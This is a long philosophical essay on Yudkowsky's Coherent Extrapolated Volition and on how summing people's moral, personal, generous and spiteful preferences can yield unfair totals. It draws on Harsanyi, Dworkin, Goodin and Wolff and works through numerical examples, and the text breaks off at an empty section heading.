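Yudkowsky listed love, laughter, fairness, fun, morality and "naughtiness" among the things that people care about and that his proposal would extrapolate. The proposal would extrapolate all of a person's thoughts, with their thoughts about morality as a special case. It gave no special place to a particular morality that someone believed should be the whole of the law. Yudkowsky said that if some chain of moral reasoning would convince every open-minded person, the extrapolation would arrive at it anyway, but he didn't expect this to happen.

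He included so much because he thought an AI with a short list of good principles could do terrible things. He imagined human psychology as a sum of hundreds of drives, and a designer who copied only the first ten into an AI. The AI would ignore the rest. It might protect people from every danger by taking away their freedom, as the robots do in the story *With Folded Hands*. Even if the ten principles were good, people would lose everything not on the list.

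This is a strong argument against short lists, but it doesn't show that morality is too narrow a target. Most moral views already give weight to people's freedom and fun, and a utilitarian who ignored fun would be applying utilitarianism badly. A moral target would leave out the special weight that each person gives to their own fun. For example, an AI could value everyone's jokes and holidays without giving Fred's extra weight because Fred does.

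The 2004 proposal, however, is based on what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up farther together and "were more the people we wished we were". This last condition can have moral effects. Yudkowsky imagined that Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and made up that reason. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concluded that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

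The correction comes from Fred's own ideals. If he had been proud of his hatred and wanted to hate Steve more, the same condition might have made things worse for Steve, at least until other parts of the extrapolation counteracted it. For Ruth, the condition might remove some envy or impatience, but it would not remove her love for Mia, because she doesn't want to love Mia less and would probably think worse of herself if she did.

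Yudkowsky set another condition that makes volition more likely to match morality. A person's volition should take into account only the desires that the person would want it to. Ruth thinks that the hospital should ignore who the children's parents are, so she might want an AI to leave out her hope for Mia when it decides how to assign the dose, just as a judge might ask a colleague to take a case involving her brother. Her volition about that decision would then match her moral judgment.

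But this depends on Ruth. A less scrupulous parent might want the AI to count his hope for his son in full, and the condition doesn't rule that out. Ruth might also hesitate to withdraw her hope if she thought Daniel would keep his. Firth's observer is disinterested by definition, whereas a person's extrapolated volition becomes disinterested only if that person, on reflection, wants it to.

### What "right" means

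Yudkowsky's later account of moral language seems to bring extrapolated volition much closer to morality. Arbital proposes that when we ask what is right, we are asking what we would want after idealized reflection. On this view, a speaker's extrapolated volition at a given time fixes what is "right" for that speaker at that time, and later changes to the speaker's brain don't alter it. If someone drugged Fred into enjoying murder, murder would not become right in the sense Fred had been using.

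The 2004 essay contained a version of the same idea. Yudkowsky wrote that he could only take the answer he would give after the extrapolation and "call it the right answer". But he also wrote that the combined result for humanity would have no moral authority, and that he would have no obligation to change his mind if it did something he disagreed with. These statements are compatible if the first is about one person's volition and the second is about what billions of volitions have in common. On this reading, Fred can learn what is right from his own extrapolated volition. An AI uses CEV to find where Fred's volition agrees with everybody else's, and Fred may still think the result is wrong.

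This makes CEV consistent, but the definition of "right" has the same problem in Ruth and Daniel's case as the simplest kind of subjectivism. If their extrapolated volitions still favour different children, then it is right for Ruth that Mia wins and right for Daniel that Tom does. They would no more be disagreeing than two people who both say "I'm hungry", and they could not use the word "right" for what they do agree on.

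Yudkowsky considered this sort of problem in a 2008 dialogue called *Is Morality Preference?* One character, Subhan, argues that morality is a kind of preference, and the other, Obert, thinks it must be something more. They discuss why wanting a pie seems different from thinking it right that you should get it. Obert says a duty is something you must do whether you want to or not. Subhan replies that this is incoherent, because whatever moves you to do your duty is also something in your brain. He adds that taste in food is certainly a preference, even though you can't decide to make salad taste better to you than cheeseburgers.

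The two characters disagree partly because they use "want" in different senses. If "want" refers to a total preference, Subhan is right that anyone who freely does her duty wants to do it, all things considered. But a total preference has parts, and Obert is right that a belief about duty is a different part from a craving for pie. Subhan's argument shows only that both are in the brain, which doesn't make them the same kind of thing, since beliefs about geometry are in the brain too.

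In the sequel, *Is Morality Given?*, Obert insists that his wants do not change what is right. Subhan asks how anyone could tell a universe where murder is wrong from one where it is right. Yudkowsky warns at the top that neither character represents his own position, so Subhan's lines are not evidence that he thinks morality is just preference.

Yudkowsky's own position, explained in later discussions, lies between the two. He thinks our moral standards are stored only in our brains but are about things like fairness and happiness, not about our brains. In his example, Gary refuses a pill that would change his preferences, because changing what he wants would not change what is right. Yudkowsky also distinguished personal preferences from other goods by how we justify them. If you like rocky road ice cream, it is a good choice for you because you like it, but people who oppose murder don't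 think their opposition is what makes it bad.

This separates morality from tastes, but not from love. Ruth would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to Mia, for much the same reason as Gary. If Ruth took the pill, Mia would still be ill and would still be her daughter. Ruth doesn't think her own desire is what makes it right for Mia to live, so her love falls on the same side of Yudkowsky's distinction as Gary's concern for fairness. Yudkowsky allowed that Gary's standard of what is right might mention Gary, insofar as Gary ultimately values his own welfare. It is hard to see why Ruth's standard could not mention Mia in the same way.

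Yudkowsky's examples of fairness suggest a narrower view. Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, discusses a case in which three people find a pie and one of them wants all of it. Yudkowsky answers that a fair division gives each of them a third, whatever any of them wants, so the greedy person's desire doesn't change what is fair even for him. But on the official definition, if he were just as greedy after reflection, it would be "right" in his sense for him to get the whole pie.

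A defender of the definition could say that "right" refers only to the impartial part of a person's extrapolated volition. That would restore Ruth and Daniel's agreement. It would also bring the theory very close to Firth's, because full information would not pick out the impartial part and someone would have to specify it. If the definition instead included all of the extrapolated volition, it would be better to call the result "what I would want" and use another word for what is right.

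### One house and a hundred people

Even if each person's extrapolated volition is full of personal wants, CEV may not be, because the AI is supposed to act only where volitions cohere. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky explaining that "coherent" means the AI should act on the parts of people's volitions that agree and keep satisfactory options open elsewhere, not that the volitions will turn out to agree. This requirement can exclude many selfish wants without any moral test.

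Suppose a hundred people live on an island with one house on a hill. Each wants the house and would be sorry to see anyone else get it. One person favours the wish "Alice gets the house" and 99 oppose it. The same is true of "Bob gets the house" and the other 98 wishes of this kind, so the AI would act on none of them. All 100 people may favour the wish "nobody takes the house by force". The AI would then stop anyone from taking the house by force, but it would not give the house to anyone just because they want it.

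This works only if the AI counts support for outcomes. If it counted support for sentences, it would find 100 islanders in favour of "I get the house" and conclude that they were unanimous, even though Alice wants a future in which she has the house and Bob wants one in which he has it. Yudkowsky avoids this by describing coherence as agreement about which possible futures to steer towards or away from.

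The islanders need not care about fairness. Alice would most like a rule that nobody except her may take the house by force, but nobody else would support it. The other 99 will support a rule against force only if it covers her too. The veil of ignorance gets a similar result by hiding from people who they are, whereas the islanders know who they are but can't favour themselves because their rivals wouldn't agree to it.

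Yudkowsky's rules would also make it easier for the islanders to ban something than to bring it about, because he thought an AI should need less agreement to prevent a narrow range of bad futures than to steer humanity into a narrow range of good ones. A ban on violence leaves most of the island's possible futures open, whereas choosing an owner for the house rules out nearly all of them. Yudkowsky also guessed that CEV would choose a small set of background rules for everyone to live under and would not try to arrange the details of individual lives.

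Yudkowsky offered another reason to expect the kinder parts of human nature to survive extrapolation. When two groups hate each other, each wants the other to suffer, and these wishes cancel out. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes for people add up, which he compared to the photons in a laser.

Partial wants cancel in these examples because they conflict, but partial wants don't always conflict. Suppose the hospital had a dose for every child. Ruth would still want Mia to recover far more than she wanted any other child to, and for the same personal reason. But nobody would oppose Mia's recovery and most people would mildly support it, so Ruth's wish would easily pass the coherence test. When there is only one dose, her wish fails the test because it conflicts with Daniel's equally strong wish, and whether either wish is moral makes no difference to the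 result.

Whether the islanders' hatreds cancel also depends on how many people are on each side. They cancel if 50 islanders want the other 50 to be miserable and the other 50 want the same for them, but not if 80 islanders hate the other 20.

### When most people want the same wrong thing

A majority can want something at a minority's expense without hating anyone. Suppose 80 of the islanders live in a dry town and the other 20 live in a valley. The 80 want to flood the valley to make a reservoir. Each has a purely selfish reason, but they all want the same outcome, so their preferences add up instead of cancelling.

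The 20 valley people have some protection, because coherence is not a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky wrote that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%, and that it should be easier to prevent coherence than to create it. He gave no formula, but as an illustration we can multiply the number of people on each side by the strength of their wish and count opposition double. If the 80 townspeople want the reservoir with a strength of 1 and the 20 valley people oppose it with a strength of 3, there are 80 points for it and 120 against, so the valley is safe. But if the townspeople get thirstier and their wish doubles in strength, the 160 points in favour outweigh the opposition.

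Strength of feeling can also protect moral minorities. Arbital suggests that a small group who strongly objected to cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, because most people would gain little from being cruel once a superintelligence could provide everything they needed. This is plausible, but the group's power would again come from how strongly it felt, not from being right. A small group that objected equally strongly to music would have the same power, unless reflection changed its members' minds.

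Yudkowsky described a much worse case. Suppose only 20% of people are nice, even after extrapolation, and the other 80% have what he called "bastard volitions". Selfishness would stop the 80% from voting for a world in which they suffered. But they might vote for a rule that anyone with computing power may do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The rule would harm none of the billions of people whose volitions the AI extrapolated. Only the 20% who cared about fairness would object, and they would be outvoted. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

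The rule in this case is perfectly general, since it names nobody and gives the same permission to anyone with a computer. It passes the coherence test in the same way as the islanders' rule against taking the house by force. But everyone whom force might threaten has a say in the islanders' rule, while the computer owners' future victims have no say in this one. So we can't assume that a rule is moral because it is general and selfish people agree on it, since they may agree only because the people who would object are absent.

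The majority could also change the rules of the extrapolation. Yudkowsky imagined the 80% voting to exclude the 20%, or to make sure that the 20% grew into selfish bastards too. Two days after writing the essay, he revised it to say that a sufficiently strong win might have to be enough to rewrite the whole process, because otherwise humanity could be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He then regarded his rules about coherence as a guess about a nice place to live, which might or might not belong in the starting design. Allowing such rewrites makes it easier to correct the designers' mistakes, but also easier for a united majority to remove whatever protects everyone else.

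How likely any of this is depends on what people are like after long reflection, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had only intuition to go on. He doubted that most people had no wish to be better. But nearly everyone in the coin experiments had some moral standards, and many still gave themselves the easier task. A wish to be better gives the beings in the computer some protection only if it is stronger than people's desire for what they would gain by hurting them.

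### Deleting the names

One way to prevent selfish volitions from winning would be to remove references to particular people. Yudkowsky used this idea to answer critics who asked how he could call his proposal fair. They imagined a man called Dennis who thinks fairness requires him to own the whole world. Yudkowsky asked the critics what advice they would give him about Dennis. He said he would delete their names from the advice before reading it, so they couldn't tell him to give them the world instead. Even if they were entirely selfish, their best general advice would be not to listen to people like Dennis.

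Yudkowsky applied the same test to himself, with al-Qaeda programmers as the advisers. Suppose they were building a superintelligence and were afraid of making a terrible mistake. They might ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building one. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be pointless, since he wouldn't do it. They would have to find advice that could rescue someone from deep errors he didn't know he was making, and then follow it themselves. Yudkowsky thought they would advise him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself and to include the whole world, because they could not get him to include only Islam.

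Deleting names resembles Firth's requirement that the observer have no desires that depend on names or on the word "my". If we deleted the names from what Ruth and Daniel want, "give the dose to Mia" and "give the dose to Tom" would both become "give the dose to", and a doctor couldn't tell who should get it. The parents would have to use a general principle such as drawing lots. This would make their hopes much more like their moral judgments.

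But Yudkowsky applied it to advice about which AI to build, not to what people want. An AI built on that advice extrapolates Dennis's volition along with everybody else's, including his wish that he in particular own the world. That wish then drops out because billions of people oppose it. So the designers choose the procedure impartially, but the procedure works on wants that can favor particular people.

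The test also has a familiar loophole, since Dennis can leave out his name and propose that the world should belong to the tallest man born in his village on a certain day. That is easy to spot, but other descriptions are harder to dismiss. In a comment on the Arbital page, several imaginary people argue about whose volitions should count. Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their present influence. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count people who would have existed in future generations. Neither mentions herself, and a disinterested person could believe either principle, so deleting names would not tell us whether Carol and Evelyn believe theirs.

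### Respect for someone who would respect you

In 2010, Yudkowsky suggested filtering the possible extrapolations of a person instead of excluding people whose values might be vengeful or fanatical, as some had argued the designers should. An extrapolation would pass if the extrapolated person would take into account the volition of someone who would unconditionally take theirs into account.

The word "unconditionally" matters because even a selfish person has a good reason to be nice to someone who will be nice only in return. But suppose Grace will respect Dennis's wishes whatever he does. He gains nothing by respecting hers, so if he does it anyway, he must care about her at least a little. Extrapolations of Dennis that ended in pure selfishness would fail the test, and so would those that ended in fixed values with no room for what anyone else wanted. Yudkowsky hoped the test would also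 exclude someone who lost his religious beliefs on reflection but still wanted other people to burn in hell.

He called the test "something of a hack", and it has at least two weaknesses. First, "take into account" could mean almost anything. It is unclear whether Dennis passes if he would give Grace's wishes a thousandth of the weight of his own. Second, the bastard volitions in the 80% might all pass. The test as he stated it involves only another human, so they might be considerate to anyone who was considerate to them and still not care about the beings in their computers.

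Ruth passes the test easily, because she wants Tom to live and would not steal the dose even if Daniel were certain to let her get away with it. Daniel passes too, yet they still hope for opposite results. The test excludes people who give others no weight at all, but Ruth gives others some weight, though less than she gives Mia. Only a much stricter filter, such as Firth's, would make the parents want the same result.

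Arbital later combined a filter of this kind with two votes. It imagines that 90% of humanity would happily live in a world where people could own artificial minds as slaves. The process would run as follows:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone, and then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project. The contributors' extrapolated volition can only accept or reject the result for everyone.
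2. If it rejects the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards any part of a person's volition that would not care about other people's welfare, or bother to extrapolate what they wanted, if it had unchecked power.
3. The contributors' volition votes on the new result. If it says no again, the AI shuts down safely.

The justification for discarding the selfish parts is that selfish people have no good reason to complain. If it is all right to act without regard for others, then the designers may act without regard for them. This is a good reply to Dennis, but a kind person might still object that selfish people should have an equal say because they are people, just as we don't take the vote away from citizens who use it selfishly. The argument shows that Dennis would be inconsistent to appeal to fairness, but not that the designers would be fair.

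Nothing makes the contributors disinterested. Arbital's proposal would remove any strategic reasons they had for hoping that the first result failed, and would let them reject a result only for being too horrible to allow. But the AI would extrapolate their volitions in the same way as everyone else's, with their attachments and interests included. They might well find a future horrible because of what it did to artificial minds or to the contributors themselves.

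### Whose morality is in the filter?

Any filter that removes selfish volitions because they are selfish puts some of its designers' morality into the AI. The 2010 test makes a moral claim, though one almost everybody would accept, that total disregard for other people should disqualify a volition. Yudkowsky argued strongly against such additions in 2004, and his reasons deserve serious consideration even from someone who would make an exception.

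Yudkowsky opposed additions to the design partly because he thought each one would make it more complicated, increase the chance of an error, and risk ruling out something that made more sense than the designers realised. He refused to write in a bill of rights because he expected that if he set down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also pointed out that the America of 2000 would have shocked an American of 1800, even one who owned no slaves. Marriages between black and white people would have disgusted even most abolitionists. If Americans of 1800 had added a filter to make sure that the future came out right, it might well have prevented those marriages.

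That example shows the danger of a detailed filter, but it is a weaker objection to a minimal one, because the risk increases with how much the designers specify. The abolitionists' mistake was to trust a particular moral reaction. A rule that every volition must show some concern for other people would not have banned interracial marriage, and it might have excluded some of the slave owners.

Yudkowsky's other reasons are about power. He argues that if programmers adjust a running CEV until they like the result, they have taken over the world, even if they did it for everybody's good. One reader felt uneasy about the 80% case but couldn't say why. Yudkowsky thought the reader believed some things were wrong no matter what anyone thinks, whereas CEV put them to a majority vote. But he said an AI could learn about such rights only from people who believed in them. He then asked whether the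 reader would want a small minority to have power over him on the basis of a right he didn't believe in. The reader answered that the minority should have power over themselves and not over him. That is a fair answer for a right to be left alone, but it doesn't help the beings in the computer, who need protection from others.

This argument for leaving CEV alone is weaker because the unfiltered version already contains moral choices. Someone has to decide that each living person counts equally, that the dead and other animals don't get a say of their own, and that the AI should extrapolate the people we wish we were and not the people we are. Yudkowsky also rejected giving more weight to wise and kind people, because it reminded him of taking away people's votes. These are decisions about fairness, and he accepted as much when he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still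 a decision."

Yudkowsky also said that there were things he would refuse to help people do, even if their extrapolated volitions all supported them, and that he thought it proper for a CEV to refuse as well. An unfiltered CEV could not do this, because it would refuse to help with something terrible only if enough people's extrapolated volitions opposed it, and in this case they all support it.

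His solution was to let people stop the AI but not steer it. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", he wrote. If the result was bad, the programmers could abandon it and try another reasonable definition of what humanity wants, perhaps one that started with people given a push towards altruism. He thought they should get about three tries, which he calculated would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Anyone who looked through sixteen versions for one they liked would be choosing the outcome themselves.

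The number of bits measures how many options the programmers had, not how much was at stake. One bit is enough to decide whether the beings in the computer suffer. Yudkowsky suggested that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge could not use CEV to decide, because the judge would be evaluating CEV itself. He thought the programmers should choose someone tolerant and broad-minded, and the programmers would need a moral view of their own to recognise such a person.

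## What happens when moral views and personal wants are added into one total?

An AI that extrapolated what billions of people want would have to combine the results. The simplest method is to measure how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another and add up the numbers, as many utilitarians recommend. If the numbers come from total preferences, they include people's moral views and their feelings about each other as well as what they want for themselves. This can produce totals that nobody would think fair.

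### Harsanyi's two sets of preferences

The economist John Harsanyi defended adding up people's preferences in a chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), but he first divided each person's preferences into two sets. Personal preferences guide our everyday behaviour and are rarely completely selfish, but they give more weight to ourselves, our families and our friends than to strangers. Moral preferences give everybody's interests the same weight, and Harsanyi thought they might guide our thinking only in the rare moments when we force ourselves to be impartial.

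Harsanyi imagined a millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because under socialism he would probably be a badly paid official. This preference may be sensible, but nobody would call it a moral judgment. It would become one if he chose between the two systems as though he had an equal chance of occupying any position in either. He need not forget that he is rich, as long as he tries to disregard it. Harsanyi published this idea in 1953, before Rawls wrote about the veil of ignorance, and saw it as a modern version of Adam Smith's impartial, sympathetic observer.

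In a society of n people, let U₁ be how well things go for the first person by their own personal preferences, U₂ for the second, and so on. Someone with an equal chance of being each of them can expect

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n.

Suppose one system gives three people 9, 2 and 1, and a second gives them 5, 4 and 4. The person in the best position prefers the first system because it gives him 9. If he instead had an equal chance of being each person, he could expect 4 from the first system and 4.33 from the second, so he would choose the second. As long as the number of people stays the same, the system with the highest average also has the highest total.

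Harsanyi made another argument that doesn't require imagining being someone else. He assumed that everyone's personal preferences, and the moral preferences of whoever is judging, meet the usual conditions for rational choice under risk. He also assumed that an outcome is morally better if at least one person prefers it and nobody has the opposite preference. From these assumptions, he proved that the moral ranking must be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with equal weights if the ranking treats people alike.

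The proof does not specify what counts as a personal preference. Harsanyi's sum excludes Ruth's belief in the lottery, because the sum is supposed to produce moral preferences. It includes her love for Mia, which may carry a lot of weight, since Harsanyi measured the strength of a preference partly by the risks a person would take to satisfy it.

### Dividing ten units

Suppose Alma and Bruno divide ten units of food, with Alma getting a and Bruno getting b. The value of a share to the person who eats it is its natural logarithm (ln), so an extra unit matters more to someone who has little. If both care only about their own food, the total value is ln a + ln b, which is highest when each gets 5.

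Now suppose that Alma cares about Bruno's share as much as her own, so her total preference is ln a + ln b. Bruno's is still ln b, although he agrees with Alma that 5 and 5 would be fair. The sum of their preferences is ln a + 2 ln b, which is highest when a little more food would raise it equally whether Alma or Bruno received it. This means that 1/a = 2/b, so Bruno gets 6.67 units and Alma gets 3.33. Alma wants the equal split that they both consider fair, but adding their preferences gives Bruno twice as much because she cares about his share and he doesn't care about hers.

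Spite can have the same effect. If Alma is selfish again and Bruno dislikes her enough that his preference is ln b − 0.5 ln a, the total is 0.5 ln a + ln b. This is half the total from when Alma was generous, so it ranks every division in the same order.

| | Total to maximise | Alma gets | Bruno gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | ln a + ln b | 5 | 5 |
| Alma generous, Bruno selfish | ln a + 2 ln b | 3.33 | 6.67 |
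| Alma selfish, Bruno spiteful | 0.5 ln a + ln b | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Both generous | 2 ln a + 2 ln b | 5 | 5 |

Mutual generosity does no harm here, but a generous person loses to a selfish one, and a selfish person loses to a spiteful one. Alma would do better even by her own generous standards if she could pass for selfish, because she would then get the equal division she wants. If Bruno cares about how much dinner he gets, he has a reason to cultivate his dislike of her.

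Giving Alma and Bruno the same total weight doesn't solve the problem, even though she has two wishes and he has one. If we halve both of her weights, so that they add up to 1 like his, the total becomes 0.5 ln a + 1.5 ln b and she gets only 2.5 units, because any weight she gives to Bruno now reduces the weight she puts on herself. The same adjustment does work against spite. If we shrink Bruno's two weights until their sizes add up to 1, he and Alma are back to 5 units each.

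### Counting some people twice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that totals of this kind count some people twice. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) sets out Dworkin's argument and the replies to it. Dworkin called a preference personal if it is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external if it is about what other people get. A white applicant to a law school that excludes black students may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin's distinction differs from Harsanyi's. Ruth's love for Mia is personal in Harsanyi's sense, but her wish for Mia to have the dose is external in Dworkin's.

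Dworkin thought utilitarianism was attractive because it treats each person's wishes as equally important. But if external preferences count, a person's chances depend partly on how much other people like them. In the hospital, suppose a child's recovery is worth 10 to the child and 3 to each close relative. Mia has six close relatives and Tom has only Daniel, so Mia's recovery scores 28 and Tom's scores 13. A hospital that maximised the total would give Mia the dose without a draw, even though both parents think a draw is fair. A child with no close relatives would score 10 and lose to either of them.

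One answer is that six people grieving really is worse than one. Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy, where someone else's fate affects how we feel, from commitment, where we care about something whether or not it makes us feel better. A utilitarian could count the relatives' grief, since it happens to them, and ignore any further wish. That makes the total less strange, but if the grief alone is worth 3 to each relative, it doesn't help the orphan.

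H. L. A. Hart replied that Dworkin had it backwards, and that we undercount Alma if we leave out her concern for Bruno. He was right that each person's preference enters the total only once in the ten-unit example, but Bruno's dinner enters it twice, through his preference and through Alma's. Whether that is unfair depends on whether we want to treat people's wishes equally or their shares equally. Chang similarly argues that the phrase "double counting" will persuade only people who already think external preferences should not count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase as a summary of his argument rather than as a separate argument.

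Dworkin also argued from the case of a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences count equally, so they have to regard the Nazi's view as false, and Dworkin thought it inconsistent for them to help satisfy it. Chang doesn't find a strict contradiction, because you can think a person's moral view is wrong and still count their satisfaction when they get their way. But a utilitarian who did this would become something of a pollster, asking people what they believe is just and then partly acting on their answers. Dworkin's argument would also exclude every other moral view that conflicts with utilitarianism, including humane ones such as Rawls's.

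Bernard Williams imagined a majority who find the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable and want it removed. R. M. Hare replied that no actual Nazis had wanted anything like this strongly enough to outweigh the suffering it would cause. But even weak preferences could outweigh that suffering if enough people held them. Suppose each victim loses 10,000 units and each member of the majority gains 1. Removing the minority then increases the total if the majority has more than 10,000 members for every victim. Counting their hatred at a tenth of its strength only raises that number to 100,000, which is why Chang thinks a satisfactory theory has to exclude such preferences completely.

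### Leaving out hostility

Harsanyi also wanted to exclude hatred. He had already corrected people's preferences by counting only what he called their true preferences, which are close to extrapolated volitions. He did not expect this correction to remove sadism, envy, resentment or malice, and he said these should not count even when they are someone's true preferences.

He reasoned that our moral commitments to other people come from goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. The hater remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". Spite is common enough for this to matter. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games, such as "Joy of Destruction", in which some people pay to make others worse off.

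The appeal to goodwill can justify excluding the sadist's pleasures, but the equal-chance argument cannot. If you had some chance of turning out to be the sadist, with all his tastes, you would have a selfish reason to want his pleasures counted. Chang therefore prefers to start from an ideal observer who has equal concern for everyone and would ignore any wish that conflicts with that concern. This starting point is reasonable, but it assumes more morality than the equal-chance argument does.

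Sen and Williams object that no purely formal rule identifies antisocial preferences. Defining them as all preferences whose satisfaction frustrates someone else would include wanting to win a race. If they are instead defined as preferences that refer negatively to other people's preferences, they include many ordinary moral attitudes, among them Harsanyi's own objection to envy.

Subtracting malice also creates a measurement problem. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices that reflect all of a person's motives, and what is left after the subtraction may not form a consistent scale. Bruno's malice is easy to find because it is a separate term in the example, −0.5 ln a. A man who opposes a new playground might dislike noise or the families who would use it, and he might not know how much of his opposition comes from each.

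Even if we could identify every hostile preference, excluding them would help only some of the people who lose. It would restore equal shares when Bruno is spiteful, but Alma would still get 3.33 when she is generous. To help her, we would have to exclude generous preferences too. Harsanyi later agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

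### What the remedy silences

Removing every other-regarding preference leaves ln a for Alma and ln b for Bruno, so each gets 5 units however they feel about each other. Alma can still be generous with her own food. If she cared twice as much about Bruno's share as about her own, she would give him 1.67 of her 5 units, and they would end up with 3.33 and 6.67 after all, but by her choice. If Bruno were spiteful, he could not reduce her share.

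Removing other-regarding preferences works well for two people dividing food, but it is much harder on someone whose deepest concerns are for others who have no say. Suppose Farah has spent her life trying to close the battery farms near her town. She is one of ten residents who each want the farms closed with a strength of 12, entirely for the sake of the hens, while the other 90 each want cheap eggs with a strength of 1. Closing the farms wins by 120 to 90 when every preference counts, but loses by 90 to 0 when other-regarding preferences are removed. The total then includes only those of Farah's preferences that concern her own life, perhaps for a quiet flat and decent tea.

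The complaint about double counting doesn't apply to Farah. Bruno's own preference about his dinner is already in the total when Alma adds hers, but the hens have no preference in the total, so Farah's wish counts them once. The same is true when people care about future generations.

A defender of the remedy could reply that we should count the hens directly. That would be better for them than depending on how many friends they have, as the orphan in the hospital does. But someone would then have to decide that hens count, and how much, and could not base that decision on a total that left hens out. Future people are harder to include because our choices affect who will exist.

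The dead are a harder case still, because many philosophers think nothing can now make them better or worse off. If so, a woman who wants the town to respect her grandmother's burial wishes isn't speaking for an interest that we could add separately, and if we ignore her preference, nothing else in the total reflects those wishes.

Letting such preferences back in creates a problem, though. A man who wants the law to enforce his ancestors' religion may care about the dead as deeply and sincerely as the granddaughter does. If we favor her preference because she only wants the dead left in peace, while he wants to control the living, we are judging what they want rather than how deep or other-regarding their concern is.

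Dworkin excluded more than wishes about other people's lives. He would also ignore an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more, because it depends on a moral theory. Chang objects that a planner who ignored such wishes would see a benefit in getting the ascetic to consume more, or in getting environmentalists to spend less time recycling. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two critics of Dworkin's view, mention an opera singer who performs only because she enjoys pleasing an audience, and who should stay at home if that pleasure doesn't count.

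Chang would count people's moral preferences about how to live their own lives and exclude those about how others should live. The ascetic's preference would then count, and the singer's probably would too, but Farah's wouldn't, because the farms belong to other people.

We could instead divide preferences by whether they are moral, not by whom they concern. Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, argues that if we had no moral commitments yet, we would endorse norms that satisfied all our nonmoral goals. On this approach, the hens' future seems to depend on whether Farah is fond of hens or thinks it is wrong to cage them, which is odd. Ruth's love for Mia would also stay in the total, so a child from a large family would still have an advantage.

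### Laundering

Many people would give minorities rights to protect them from hostile majorities. In *Laundering preferences* (1986), Robert Goodin calls this an output filter, because a right blocks certain results however many people want them. He prefers an input filter, which excludes certain preferences from the count. Goodin argues that a society that counts the wish to humiliate someone has already disrespected that person, even if the wish is outvoted.

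Goodin tries to justify these filters by appeal to people's own preferences. Someone may wish she were not envious, and we respect her by leaving her envy out of the total. People may also agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if everyone else does. Goodin says that even the sadist implicitly wants public policy to uphold human dignity, since he gets more satisfaction from kicking a man than a dog only because people recognise that a man has greater dignity.

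This is ingenious, but it applies only to sadists who enjoy humiliating people. A sadist who just likes to hear screams doesn't need anyone to publicly recognize his victim's dignity. For him, Goodin has to fall back on an argument like Harsanyi's, that we add up people's preferences out of respect or sympathy for them, and that sympathy can't oblige us to count a wish for cruelty.

Respecting people's preferences about their own preferences gives a better result for Alma. If we ask whether she wants her concern for Bruno to count, she will say no, because counting it gives her 3.33 units and she prefers the equal division. If Bruno is spiteful, he will not withdraw his spite, so we still need Harsanyi's exclusion for him. Together, the two filters give Alma and Bruno 5 units each in every version of the example. They also let Farah's concern for the hens count, since she does not want to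 withdraw it. But they would let through what Goodin calls "principled malevolence", at least until someone decided that it was malice and not a sincere moral view.

### Votes that answer different questions

Jean-Jacques Rousseau saw a similar difficulty in voting. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he distinguished the will of all, a sum of private wills, from the general will, which aims at the common interest. He thought that if private wills differed in many small ways, the differences would largely cancel out and the general will would remain. But if citizens formed factions, a large faction's private interest could win. He also thought a citizen voting on a law should answer whether it accords with the general will, not whether it suits him.

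If some citizens follow that advice and others don't, the result may express neither kind of will. Jonathan Wolff described this in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994). Suppose 100 people vote on a new road, half according to their own interests and half according to their view of the common good.

| | Vote yes | Would benefit | Think it good for the town |
|---|---|---|---|
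| 50 who vote by interest | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 50 who vote by the common good | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| All 100 voters | 55 | 45 | 35 |

The road passes with 55 votes. It would have lost with 45 if everyone had voted by interest, and with 35 if everyone had voted by conscience. It passes because half the town votes on whether they would gain from the road, the other half votes on whether it is a good idea, and the clerk adds up the votes as if everyone had answered the same question.

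In Wolff's own example, which Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells, 52% vote for an option that benefits a minority and that only 20% believe to be in the common good. The numbers imply that 40% of the voters gain from the option and vote for it out of self-interest. The other 60% vote by conscience, and a fifth of them choose the same option because they are wrong about what morality requires. Without those mistakes, it would have lost by 40 to 60.

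The conscientious voters in the road example are in much the same position as generous Alma. Forty-five of them would not benefit from the road, but no ballot records this because they voted for what they thought was best for the town. Some of their votes also supported the interests of the self-interested voters, who were voting for those interests themselves.

If everyone answered both questions on separate ballots, the counts would be 45 and 35. But separate ballots would not ensure honest answers, and people who wanted the road might well say it was good for the town because they wanted it.

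Goodin is more hopeful that people will resolve this themselves. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, so voting selfishly gains you almost nothing, whereas voting for what you think is right can be satisfying even if you lose. He cites evidence that American voters respond more to the state of the national economy than to their own finances, and that Thai villagers give more weight to the community as a public meeting goes on. The mixture would disappear if everybody voted for what they think is right, but if only half do, Wolff's problem arises.

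### Adding up extrapolated people

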